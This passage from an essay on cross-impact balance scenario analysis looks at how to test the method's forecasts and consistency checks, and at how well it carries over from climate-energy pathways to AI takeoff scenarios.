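Researchers also dispute whether there is enough fossil fuel for these scenarios. Some estimate that the world will produce less coal, oil and gas than any of the 40 scenarios requires. If they are right, a highly carbon-intensive century can't happen, however well the social and economic assumptions behind it support each other.

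Ordinary forecasts set a low standard for these methods to beat. According to Schweizer, past long-term forecasts of American energy demand were nearly 75% too high on average. But anyone can measure that error against actual demand, while a list of consistent futures without probabilities is difficult to score. *Polyscene* made a rare attempt to score one with its test on wars, but the random baseline it used was weak.

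The Cascade model could provide a better test, because its first matrix has been public since August 2025 and concerns 2040. Suppose the judges in 2040 accept a match if the real world differs from a consistent combination in at most two factors. For each consistent combination there are 34 ways to change one factor and 521 ways to change two, so the 11 combinations cover at most

11 × (1 + 34 + 521) = 6,116 combinations

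or 0.15% of the total. A random guess would almost never match. But someone who expected 2040 to look much like 2025 might match easily, so the model would also have to beat that forecast. And the Institute would need to say beforehand which version of the model counts.

### Did anyone decide better?

The people in Kosow's two projects mostly didn't think in terms of consistency and traceability. Kosow concludes that these are academic standards, and that more research is needed on how they relate to practical usefulness. Kosow's doctoral thesis, *The best of both worlds?* (2016), reports that CIB helped the experts analyse and reflect on their assumptions, and that it gives outsiders something definite to criticise. CIB seemed less suitable for scenarios about what people want to happen, or for those meant to involve the public.

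Users in the review by Weimer-Jehle and colleagues also praise the method's transparency. They complain that it is time-consuming, that it limits how many factors they can include, and that an expert group's "consensus" may be a majority vote or the view of its most powerful members. In one project, one group of experts took to the method easily and another was reluctant.

The evidence above describes how the work went. Experts who understand their own assumptions better may well give better advice, but they may also become more confident in the same advice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning teams to tackle the same planning problem with or without CIB, giving them equal time and comparing their choices. None of this evidence comes from such an experiment.

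Testing whether the checks find contradictions is much easier, because it doesn't require waiting to see what happens. Someone could take 20 short takeoff scenarios and plant a contradiction in ten of them. The planted contradictions would have to be as subtle as those that survive editing. Suppose a team using CIB flags nine of the ten altered scenarios, but also six of the ten sound ones. Only 9 of its 15 warnings (60%) are correct. A team that just reads carefully might find seven contradictions and raise one false alarm, a result many authors would prefer.

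### From energy systems to takeoff

Writing down influences and looking for unstated conditions should work fairly well for takeoff scenarios. Examining A1T's assumptions this way revealed a likely gap in the scenario, and the method works the same way whether the events take a century or a month.

The judgements themselves carry over less well to AI takeoff scenarios. In the study of the climate pathways, the team could quantify ten of its 13 factors, often using decades of data. The other three were the speed of change in energy technology, the quality of governance and the capacity to innovate. A takeoff matrix consists almost entirely of factors like those three. The two panels of climate experts disagreed about innovation, but they agreed about governance, which is more encouraging.

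The check also covers less of a fast scenario, because it tests for settled combinations. If institutions and markets need two years to adjust to a large change, they spend about 7% of a 30-year energy scenario adjusting, but 67% of a three-year takeoff. The check then applies to only a third of the takeoff scenario.

A matrix can easily omit takeoff altogether, as the Cascade model shows. Its factor for information technology has three states: limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. A world with superintelligence in 2040 would have to share one of these states with worlds that merely have better software. The influences that the team scored for "managed rollout" are unlikely to be right for both.

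Climate researchers have also had time to correct their mistakes. Schweizer and Kriegler published their check 12 years after the IPCC's scenarios came out, and it could still be useful because most of the century those scenarios describe was still to come. If an AI scenario described a two-year takeoff starting at publication, a check that took 12 years would come out ten years after the takeoff ended.
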